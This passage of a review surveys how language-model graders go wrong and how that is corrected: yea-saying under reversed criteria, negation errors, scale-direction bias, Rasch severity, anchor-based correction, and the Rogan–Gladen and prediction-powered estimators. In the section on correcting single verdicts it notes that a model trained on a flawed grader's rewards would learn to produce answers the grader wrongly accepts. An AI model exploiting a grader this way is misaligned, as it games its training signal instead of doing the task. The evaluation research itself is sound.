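The experiments have other limits. The grader has seven billion parameters and is far weaker than those developers now use for serious evaluation, and a model of similar size wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers. The grader's settings made its output partly random, and the researchers do not report how often its verdict changed when it graded the same input again. The results are good evidence that a weak grader can ignore the content of a criterion, but poor evidence of how often current graders do.

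### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

Bagaria and colleagues also tested how well they could predict the grader's verdicts without seeing the answers. They trained a small classifier on the text of the criteria and the grader's verdicts, then tested it on criteria it had not seen. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Criteria containing words such as "not" and "fail" were more likely to receive a "no".

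Even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable. Few answers will state the exact starting dose of a second-line drug, so "no" is a good guess for a criterion that requires it. When a criterion describes a fault, such as "fails to mention emergency care", the correct verdict on a good answer is also "no". Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain why the verdicts are predictable, which is why they ran the reversal experiments.

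A more informative test would be to train the same classifier on human verdicts about the same answers. If it predicted the human verdicts just as well as the grader's, its success would reflect how difficult the criteria are. If it predicted the grader's verdicts much better, the grader would probably be responding to wording in a way that people do not.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Negation can cause errors even when it leaves the meaning of a criterion unchanged. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for conversations between a counsellor and a client, each in an affirmative and a negated form. One criterion required the counsellor to summarise the conversation in the final turn. The negated form said that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Since the two forms mean the same thing, a grader should return the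 same verdict for both, and a yea-sayer would do so too. Only a grader that misreads one of the forms should change its verdict.

Six models changed their verdict in 12.1% of cases when the criteria were in English and in 14.1% when they were in Korean. On short conversations that the researchers constructed, a measure that also included rewordings with conditions and exceptions ranged across the six models from 2.8% to 10.1% in English, and from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano in Korean.

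In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a conversation in which the counsellor had summarised at the end. It correctly marked the affirmative criterion as met. It marked the negated Korean version as violated, and its stated reason was that the counsellor had summarised. The grader described the conversation accurately but applied the rule backwards, so a developer who checked only the description would have missed the error.

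Han and Kim had no human labels, and a language model drafted all of their materials, so some of the supposedly equivalent pairs may differ slightly in meaning. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, since most of the models occasionally answered differently when asked the same question again.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured that ordinary inconsistency and subtracted it. The graders read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. To set a baseline, each grader judged every case three times under the same policy. The researchers then reworded the policy, and three people checked that its meaning had not changed. Rewording changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than repetition alone. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to the front was the most disruptive change for three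 of the four main graders.

Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one to check whether the policy affected the graders' verdicts at all. This changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". Bagaria and colleagues' grader looks unusually insensitive by comparison, although making a policy more lenient is a different task from reversing it. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often after equivalent rewordings than after simple repetition.

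### Reversed number scales

When a grader gives a number instead of a yes or no, a researcher can reverse the scale without changing the criterion. Kim, Kim and colleagues did this with seven graders on five benchmarks in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026). On the usual five-point scale, 5 meant excellent and 1 meant very poor. On the reversed scale, 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. To compare scores from the two scales, they subtracted each reversed score from 6, so a reversed 2 became a 4.

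A preference for high numbers is the numerical counterpart of yea-saying. It makes a grader lenient on the usual scale and severe on the reversed one. Disagreement between the two scales is not enough to establish such a preference, because a grader may not reproduce its own scores. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the usual scale twice and calculated:

effect of reversal = agreement between two usual runs − agreement between a usual and a reversed run

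This correction can change which grader looks best. Without it, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 seem about equally robust on a test of summaries, where they gave the same score on both scales 80.8% and 81.9% of the time, respectively. But Gemma repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 86.2%, so reversing the scale lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and only about 4 for GPT-5.4.

The effect was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, and exceeded two points in 30. It was largest for GPT-4o mini on three of the benchmarks. On the summaries, that model used each scale consistently but used the two differently. It agreed with itself 90% of the time on the usual scale and 87% on the reversed scale in a separate check, but only 65% of the time across the two.

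Most graders were least affected when checking whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, and more affected when judging its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a grader relies less on the numbers when it has something concrete to check. That explanation fits these results, but on another benchmark safety was among the most affected categories even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

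These figures do not show whether the graders preferred high numbers, because agreement falls by the same amount whether reversing the scale makes the scores higher, lower or merely different. The experiment shows that the direction of the scale matters, but not that the usual direction makes graders lenient.

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to average the two directions:

averaged score = (usual score + 6 − reversed score) ÷ 2

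Suppose a summary deserves a 3 and the grader always picks a number one too high. It gives a 4 on both the usual scale and the reversed scale. The reversed 4 converts to a 2, so the average is the correct 3. If the grader adds one point on the usual scale but nothing on the reversed scale, the average is 3.5, so averaging removes only half of the bias.

On the two benchmarks with human ratings, averaged scores agreed with those ratings better than scores from a single usual run in 13 of 14 combinations. On the other three benchmarks, which test whether a grader scores the better of two answers higher, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations. However, the average of any two runs tends to be better than one run because some random error cancels out.

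A fairer comparison gives each method two runs. Kim and colleagues did this for four open models on all five benchmarks. None of the 20 combinations showed a clear advantage for averaging one usual and one reversed run over both two usual runs and two reversed runs. Gemma's results on one benchmark suggest why. Mixing directions was 2.8 points more accurate than two usual runs, but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed runs. Most of the gain apparently came from the reversed scale working better for Gemma, and little came from opposite biases cancelling.

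### Averaging a criterion and its reversal

The same arithmetic applies to yes/no verdicts, which Kim and colleagues did not test. Suppose a grader marks 80% of a set of answers as meeting a criterion and 40% of the same answers as meeting its exact reversal. Without bias, the two rates would add up to 100%, not 120%.

corrected yes rate = (yes rate on the criterion + 1 − yes rate on the reversal) ÷ 2 = (0.80 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.70

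bias = (yes rate on the criterion + yes rate on the reversal − 1) ÷ 2 = (0.80 + 0.40 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.10

The bias raises both yes rates by 10 points, from 70% to 80% and from 30% to 40%.

As with questionnaires, this correction assumes that the bias adds the same amount in both directions, which is less natural for yes/no verdicts than for a five-point scale. Under the guessing model, the grader would have to ignore the content and say yes 20% of the time. When it did judge the content, its yes rate would be (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 75%. Assuming a constant shift in log-odds and equally good answers gives 71%. With a bias of this size, the choice of model changes the corrected rate by up to five points, and we can't tell which model is right from the two yes rates alone.

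Nor do the two rates show how often the grader contradicted itself. Both columns below produce yes rates of 80% and 40%.

| Verdicts on 100 answers | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to the criterion, no to the reversal | 60 | 50 |
| No to the criterion, yes to the reversal | 20 | 10 |
| Yes to both | 20 | 30 |
| No to both | 0 | 10 |

Grader B contradicted itself on twice as many answers as Grader A, but its ten double noes offset ten of its double yeses, and both graders have a corrected rate of 70%. The average alone hides the difference in contradictions, so it is better to publish all four counts. The contradictions also matter if the verdicts are used as rewards in training, because averaging gives half credit to any answer with contradictory verdicts, whether the answer is good or bad. Averaging can therefore correct the average reward without identifying which answers deserved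 credit.

The corrected yes rate can still be too high if the grader has low standards. For example, a grader with no preference for "yes" might accept 70% of answers when only half meet the criterion. On the reversed criterion, it would report the fault in 30%. The two yes rates add up to 100%, so the estimated bias is zero and the corrected rate is still 70%.

### Telling yea-saying, halo and missed negations apart

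A grader may answer "yes" to both a criterion and its reversal for reasons other than yea-saying. A polished answer may lead it to treat every "yes" as a point in the answer's favour, even when the criterion describes a fault, which would be a form of halo effect. The grader may also overlook the "not" in the reversed criterion and judge the original twice.

A researcher can reverse the criterion "The answer mentions side effects" with a negation ("does not mention side effects") or a polar opposite ("leaves out side effects"). The table lists the verdicts each cause would produce in its pure form, first on the criterion and then on the reversal.

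| Answer and form of reversal | Correct | Yea-saying | Halo | Missed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, mentions side effects; "does not mention" | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| Polished, omits side effects; "does not mention" | no, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no |
| Polished, mentions side effects; "leaves out" | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, no |
| Blank; "leaves out" | no, yes | yes, yes | no, no | no, yes |

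The first row is the ordinary reversal test, which cannot separate the causes. The second separates missed negations from the other two causes, because a grader that overlooks "not" makes errors that depend on the answer. Replacing the negation with a polar opposite, as in the third row, should remove those errors. Another check is to use a negated sentence that means the same as the original, like those of Han and Kim.

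A reversed item tests for acquiescence reliably only if it is the exact opposite of the original, so that consistent answers must include one yes and one no. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and posed the same question about each of two options. For "Is Luna the better choice?", the average yes rate over both options was 48%, close to the 50% that consistent answers would give. For "Should I go with Luna?" it was 71%. The higher figure may not reflect a preference for "yes", since both names could be good. GPT-3.5 Turbo gives clearer evidence of such a preference. It said yes to 91% of the "better choice" questions, so it must often have called each of two options better than the other.

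A researcher can also avoid the word "yes" by naming the options, such as by asking whether the answer "mentions" or "leaves out" side effects. If the grader then wrongly accepts fewer answers, a preference for "yes" probably contributed to its errors, because a generous grader would still tend to choose "mentions". When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, older models lost much of their tendency to agree with a user who wrote "right?", so part of that tendency had been a habit of answering "yes".

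Naming the options changes more than the answer word, though. Listing both choices in Parikh's question lowered the yes rate from 48% to 31%, even though the models were still answering yes or no. Dong and colleagues found that a model's ranking on their test of discrimination was fairly stable under most rewordings, but less so when they offered lettered options with "No" first. A sensible test would use both orders and both assignments of letters, and compare the averages.

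Giving a grader a blank answer is like giving a person the questionnaire without questions, except that the grader's verdict can be correct, while no response to a missing question can be. A blank answer does fail to mention side effects, and it meets any requirement not to mention something. *CoCA* (2026) similarly instructs its grader that the answer "Apples are red" meets the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". A researcher who counted every yes to a blank answer as an error would therefore mistake correct verdicts for yea-saying.

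The same difference complicates a common statistical correction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models can still have extreme preferences for one answer, and describes a method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021. They gave a model an input with no content, measured how strongly it favoured each answer, and divided that preference out of its later answers. This works when the empty input gives no reason to favour either answer. But if a grader outputs "no" for a blank answer because it is blank, dividing out that "no" would make the grader more lenient towards real answers. Blank answers are therefore safer as a test than as a correction, unless the researcher pairs each criterion with its opposite so that "yes" is correct half the time.

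If a grader says yes to both a criterion and its reversal for a blank answer, this points to yea-saying, because a blank answer has no qualities that could impress the grader. A polished answer to a different question makes a useful comparison. If the grader handles the blank answer correctly but says yes to both versions of the criterion for the polished one, halo is the more likely cause. The earlier experiment with answers consisting only of "Yes" or "Sure" had neither this comparison nor a reversed criterion, so it could not identify the cause.

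Real graders may well combine these errors, and the mix may change from one criterion to the next, as the results in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggest. The test therefore needs many criteria and some repeated runs. Otherwise, a single awkward reversal or a grader's inconsistency between runs could be mistaken for a response style.

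## Rater models and human-labelled anchors applied to language-model graders

Reversed criteria cannot show whether a grader's standards are too low or too high, so researchers also need human marks on the same work. Several studies from 2026 evaluate language-model graders with the methods that exam boards use on human raters.

### Twelve graders and the same essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, three times each. The exam's rubric has five competencies, whose scores add up to a total between 0 and 1,000. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 essays in English. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Since every grader marked every essay, the graders could be compared without chains of shared essays to link them, and simple averages ranked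 them by severity in the same order as a many-facet Rasch model did.

The table shows six of the twelve. The typical error is the root mean square difference from the human score. Its square equals the square of the average difference plus the square of the remaining error, and the last column is calculated from this relation.

| Grader | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores | Typical error | Typical error without the average difference |
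|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

Severity spanned 219 points, from Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 30 points above the human scores, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 189 below, but the correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding 100 points to every mark would not change a correlation, so a school that chose its grader by correlation would learn nothing about severity. The last column shows that the harshest grader has the smallest remaining error and the only lenient one has the largest.

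Eleven of the twelve graders were harsher than the human reference, but that reference is fairly weak, because the scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, with one set of marks per essay and no record of who gave them. If the markers were generous, all twelve graders would look harsher than they are, though the 219-point spread would not change. The English essays have a better reference, with two trained raters for each essay, and all eleven graders were harsher than those raters on all four sets of essays. Marking essays on a scale therefore seems to make these models severe, unlike many of the yes/no tasks described earlier.

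The two trained raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the eleven graders' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Comparing these ranges is unfair to the graders because a range tends to widen with more raters. Using standard deviations, Sunkavalli found that the graders varied 8 to 15 times as much as the pair. Human raters can also differ widely. The 18 specialists in the German exam spanned 4.6 logits, while these graders spanned 2.7 on the Portuguese essays, although logits from different exams are only roughly comparable.

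Averaging several marks of an essay from the same grader does little to correct for differences in severity between graders. Those differences made up 17% of the variance in the scores, while differences between repeated marks by the same grader made up only 8%.

The audit also looked for halo, measured as the correlation between a grader's marks for different competencies after the Rasch model accounted for essay quality. The registered comparison suggested more halo in the graders (0.26 on average) than in trained raters (0.15), but it compared Portuguese essays with English ones. When Sunkavalli had the graders mark the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, no grader showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. In a test with six cheaper models, asking for each competency in a separate request roughly halved the graders' halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

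### Anchor essays and the pass mark

The simplest correction for severity is to have people mark a few anchor essays, find the average difference between the grader's marks and theirs, and subtract it from all the grader's marks. Sunkavalli tested this on essays not used to calculate the correction. The typical error, averaged over the twelve graders, fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

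These diminishing returns are what elementary statistics would predict. If *s* is the typical error that remains after a perfect correction, an average difference estimated from *n* essays adds a little error of its own:

typical error with *n* anchors = *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

With *s* at 159.5, this formula reproduces all three published figures. Ten essays give most of the possible improvement, and a thousand would be hardly better than a hundred.

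Even with its leniency removed, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than giving every essay the average human mark. The audit's figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, so that method would produce a typical error of about 180. Fitting a straight line to the anchors, which can also stretch or compress the marks, reduced the average error to 154. That is about the limit for a grader whose marks correlate at 0.52 with the human ones, because 180 × √(1 − 0.52²) is also 154. The correlation therefore cannot be used to detect severity, but it largely determines how good the marks can be after correction for severity. Some of the remaining error must also come from the human scores.

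The consequences are clearest at a pass mark. Sunkavalli set one at 600 points and examined Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap graders. Before correction, 56% of all essays passed according to the human score but failed according to the grader, and 1% did the reverse. After correction with 100 anchor essays, the figures were 10% and 16%. Raising all the marks fixed most of the wrong fails but also let many weak essays pass, so 26% of the essays still got the wrong result.

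A single correction also assumes that a grader is equally harsh on good and bad essays. On the Portuguese essays, the graders marked the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human markers had underrated. Sunkavalli avoided this problem on the English essays by sorting them by one trained rater's marks and comparing the graders' marks with the other rater's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. Anyone relying on a correction should check it separately for weak and strong work.

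A developer also cannot carry a correction for severity over to a new rubric. When the graders gave the same Portuguese essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, some graders' severity changed by as much as 0.79 standard deviations, or roughly 140 points. Rewording the English rubric changed the graders' order of severity, although rewording the Portuguese one hardly did.

### New versions of a grader

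Human raters drift as they tire or gain experience, but a language-model grader can change suddenly when its provider replaces the model. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points harsher from 4.5 to 4.6. Claude Opus became 19 points harsher from 4.5 to 4.6, and Llama became 71 points harsher from 3.3 to 4. Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than its predecessor. Neither the provider nor the model family predicted the direction of the change.

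If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups, the second group's writing would appear three-quarters of a standard deviation worse than the first's. Correcting each version's scores with its own 100 anchor essays removes this false decline on average and leaves an error of no more than 13 points in 95% of cases.

Keeping the old version is not always possible. The provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so only eleven models marked the English essays.

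A developer can detect a change without human marks by having the old and new versions mark the same essays and testing whether the average difference is zero. The difference between versions had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points across essays, depending on the pair. With 20 essays, the average difference therefore has a standard error of 11 to 23 points, small enough to reveal a shift of 133 points but not one of 19. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the small change in Opus took about 100 essays.

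Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that only severity would change. A developer who tracked only agreement would probably have noticed that something had changed, but not whether the new version was harsher or more lenient.

### A human scale for hate speech

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol placed language models on a scale already calibrated from human ratings. More than 11,000 people had rated 50,070 social media comments on ten items, which ranged from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for mass killing. A many-facet Rasch model had turned these ratings into a hatefulness score for each comment and a difficulty for each item. Sachdeva and Boudol kept those values fixed and estimated the severity of nine language models from their ratings of 70 comments, each of which had more than 200 human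 ratings. Fixing the comments' scores sets the scale's zero point, as benchmark essays do.

The items on this scale describe faults, so a rater with low severity readily agrees that a comment is hateful and is therefore harsh on whoever wrote it. All nine models had lower severity than the median human rater, from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Between two adjacent answers, Llama's odds of choosing the one that rated the comment as more hateful were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily.

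The usual agreement statistics showed few problems. On nine of the ten items, the nine models agreed with one another more closely than people did, and their agreement with the median human answer ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

The Rasch analysis showed that a model's severity depended on the item. Of the 90 combinations of model and item, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models were especially likely to label a comment hate speech, but most tended not to label it as dehumanising people or calling for violence or mass killing. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both people and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models agreed that it was genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the extreme items more literally. A habit of agreeing would not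 explain this, because those items use an agree-disagree scale and the habit would raise the models' ratings.

The analysis also found problems with the answer options. On a working five-point scale, it should take more hatefulness to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". For the items on dehumanisation, violence and mass killing, the models' estimated thresholds were out of order, so some of the middle options were never the most likely answer for any comment. Agreement among the models on the violence item was still fairly high, at 0.76, because raters can agree well while neglecting some of the options if they all neglect the same ones. The fault may lie more in the scale than in the models, since human raters had similar trouble with the item on mass killing, and the remedy is to merge options.

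Finally, severity depended on the order of the questions and on which group a comment was about, neither of which should matter. Reversing the question order made most models less ready to flag comments, and the effect was significant for the four least capable. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Subtracting one number per model would not remove any of these differences.

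Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose checking that a grader is stable before asking whether it is lenient. They add typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the grader's instructions, and compare the grader with people only if its measurements remain stable. They count a grader as lenient or strict if it spreads answers out as widely as people do but places them higher or lower overall. But their model assumes that quality is centred on zero for each grader, so it may well miss a shift that affects every answer equally.

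### The Rogan–Gladen correction

For yes/no verdicts, the anchors are answers with human labels. They allow a researcher to estimate the grader's true-positive rate (TPR) and true-negative rate (TNR), and then to work backwards from its yes rate to the true share of good answers. Rearranging the earlier formula for the yes rate gives:

yes rate = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × true rate

true rate = (yes rate + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

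Rogan and Gladen published the second line in 1978 as a way to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model graders and supply confidence intervals.

The graders of programming feedback described earlier typically have a TPR of about 0.96 and a TNR of about 0.25. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, a grader with exactly these rates should approve about 94.4% of all the feedback. Putting 0.944 into the formula gives 0.194 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.92, so the correction approximately recovers the true share of valid feedback.

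But this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the yes rate. The grader's scores show only 0.21 of any true difference, so the correction divides by 0.21, which recovers the full difference but also multiplies every error by 4.8. If the yes rate were one point lower, at 0.934, the estimate would be 0.88, and if it were one point higher, it would be 0.97. Any yes rate above 0.96 would imply that more than 100% of the feedback was valid.

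Errors in the two rates also affect the estimate. Lowering the TPR from 0.96 to 0.95 raises the estimate from 0.92 to 0.97, while raising the TNR from 0.25 to 0.30 raises it only to 0.94. Although the low TNR is this grader's obvious weakness, a small error in the TPR has a larger effect because most of the feedback is valid. Lee and colleagues therefore advise labelling a small pilot sample before deciding how many good and bad answers to label. For this grader, their variance formula gives five or six good answers for every bad one.

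### Prediction-powered inference

A researcher with human labels could also ignore the grader and report the share of labelled answers that people approved. Prediction-powered inference starts from the grader's yes rate on the unlabelled answers and subtracts the grader's average excess on the labelled ones:

true rate = yes rate on unlabelled answers − (yes rate on labelled answers − human rate on labelled answers)

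Suppose a grader approves 94% of several thousand answers. On 200 others chosen at random, it approves 95% and people approve 92%. Subtracting that three-point difference from 94% gives an estimate of 91% for the share of the larger set that people would approve. The formula doesn't divide by a small number, which would magnify errors.

A refined version, called PPI++, decides how much weight (λ) the grader deserves:

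true rate = human rate on labelled answers + λ × (yes rate on unlabelled answers − yes rate on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the previous formula, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value is high for a grader that tracks the human labels closely and near zero for one that does not.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of each method in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The table gives 95% margins of error, calculated from their formulas, for 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited grader verdicts. The weak grader is the one described above. The strong grader has the TPR (0.911) and TNR (0.889) of Claude Opus 4.8 on the recordings of computer-using agents, where 43% of the runs were successful.

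| Method | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.7 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±14.7 points | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 points | ±4.2 points |

With the weak grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction is four times less precise than counting the human labels alone. Even PPI++ gains almost nothing, because unlimited verdicts from this grader add only as much information as about 12 extra human labels. The strong grader makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 540.

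Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that does better than chance. Rogan–Gladen uses the labelled answers only to estimate the grader's error rates, not as direct evidence of how many answers are good. Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan–Gladen is still more precise than human labels alone. If a grader is equally accurate on good and bad answers, its accuracy must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are good. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

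Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, with human labels for 10% of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is almost uninformative, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so these graders seem to have added no precision.

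An important advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the labelled answers don't have to contain the same share of good ones as the answers under test. Suppose a researcher measures the weak grader's error rates on a set with equal numbers of valid and invalid items. The grader approves 85.5% of this set, 35.5 points more than the true 50%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract that excess from the grader's 94.4% approval rate on the new feedback and estimate that only 59% is valid. Rogan–Gladen would still give 92%. Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled random sample of the answers under test, and a new sample whenever those answers change.

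### Error rates that differ between models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for every model it grades can give badly wrong estimates. Two graders marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimates from one of the graders, Mistral Large.

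| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw yes rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw yes rates put the wrong model ahead. Correcting them with shared error rates made the error much larger and gave an interval that overstated the certainty of the result. This happened because Mistral Large was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's, with TPR + TNR − 1 at 0.38 for Qwen's and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its interval also missed the true value.

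Fiedler recommends publishing the error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, before making any comparison. This is sensible, but it does not guarantee that sharing rates between models is safe. In mathematics, the error rates for the two models did not differ significantly and the models were almost equally accurate, but the correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. This check also requires labelled answers from each model, which takes much of the labour that sharing was supposed to save.

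### Votes, vetoes and regression

In *Beyond Consensus*, the study of programming feedback, Jain and colleagues tested remedies that combine several graders. They judged each remedy by its largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback for any of the six models with human labels. The worst single grader was off by 17.6 points. A majority vote among the fourteen graders was off by 14.8, mostly because nearly 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. After the researchers repaired most of those verdicts, the error fell to 4.8 points.

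They then let any four graders overrule the majority and reject an item. This veto reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, and it worked almost as well without the repairs, because a missing verdict does not count towards a rejection.

The veto still rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its estimates were good because its errors nearly cancelled. Given 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, it would wrongly accept about 52 and wrongly reject about 42, so it would overestimate the share of valid items by only one percentage point. About two-thirds of the items it rejected would be valid. On a set with equal numbers of valid and invalid items, the same veto would approve 82%, 32 points too many. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four votes was the right number for this mix of feedback.

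Their last remedy is a regression that applies the yes-rate formula to every pair of grader and model. From 196 observed yes rates, it estimates the share of valid feedback for each of the fourteen models and the TPR and TNR of each of the fourteen graders, while keeping the estimates close to any available human labels. With no human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points because, as with a panel of essay raters, the yes rates alone cannot distinguish lenient graders from good feedback. With labelled feedback from one model, the regression matched the best vote, and with labelled feedback from five, it was off by 1.2 points.

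The last figure makes the regression look somewhat better than it is. Calibrating on five of the six labelled models left only one to test, so the 1.2 points is an average of single errors, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six. The method also assumes that each grader has the same error rates for every model, which was false in Fiedler's biology test. Labelling the five additional models took Jain and colleagues an estimated 200 hours. Still, one labelled model improved the regression more than any number of extra graders could have.

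### Correcting a single verdict

A developer cannot tell from an accurate average which verdicts were wrong. The chance that an item of feedback is valid rises only from 92.5% to 94% when the weak grader approves it, and is still 66% when the grader rejects it. The best guess is "valid" in both cases, so someone deciding about single items would do better to ignore this grader.

The Rogan–Gladen formula does not solve this problem. Applied to one verdict at a time, it turns every yes into 1.19 and every no into −3.57. These values average out to the correct rate over many answers, but a wrongly accepted answer gets 1.19, the same as a correctly accepted one. A model trained with these values as rewards would still learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

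Correcting a single verdict requires more information about that answer, such as a clearer criterion, a better grader or a human check. Since people can check only some answers, developers might want to send them the ones on which graders disagree. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people and models find the same cases hard. Eight people and 17 fairly small open models rated 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the models' ratings, and counted a case as hard if its ratings were far from the Rasch model's predictions.

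The three expert raters' estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.69 with those of the seven largest models, but the two groups' measures of difficulty had a correlation of only 0.09. The true correlation for difficulty is probably higher, because a measure based on three people is noisy. In the full panels, 75% of judgments about factual consistency were hard for the models and 51% were hard for people, while for coherence the figures were 35% and 57%. Human checks may therefore be most useful for factual consistency, where people can often settle cases that the models cannot.

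A reviewer who checks only the items graders disagree on will miss the errors that all the graders make. At least a quarter of the invalid programming feedback got past all fourteen of Jain and colleagues' graders. To find such errors, the reviewer also has to check a random sample of the answers that every grader accepted.

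## Premises of the analogy between human and model leniency

Psychologists and exam boards developed reversed items, severity corrections and panels of raters for people. Whether these methods work on language-model graders depends on how closely the graders' leniency resembles the human kind. The case for borrowing them is that human corrections will work on graders if:

1. excess yeses come from a disposition that is indifferent to content;
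2. the disposition is stable across criteria and tasks;
3. reversing a criterion changes only what "yes" means;
4. raters err independently enough to check one another;
5. the work graded does not adapt to the grader.

Few methods depend on all five premises, so a false premise rules out only some of them. Averaging a grader's scores on a criterion and its reversal works only if the leniency does not depend on content and the criterion can be cleanly reversed. Subtracting a grader's severity requires that severity to be stable, and voting requires independent errors. An error rate measured in advance applies only to later work that resembles the work used to measure it.

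### Indifference to content

Human acquiescence satisfies this premise by definition, since it is a tendency to agree regardless of content. Measured acquiescence satisfies it less well because it also reflects carelessness and honest trouble with the wording. An essay rater would satisfy it by being equally severe on all essays, but some raters are harsh mainly on weak ones.

The usual explanations for human leniency are motives such as saving effort, being polite and avoiding conflict. A model grader never has to face whoever wrote the answer, and the closest thing to effort that a developer can vary is how much the model reasons before its verdict. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared low and medium reasoning effort in ten models that checked answers to hard exam questions. Lower effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

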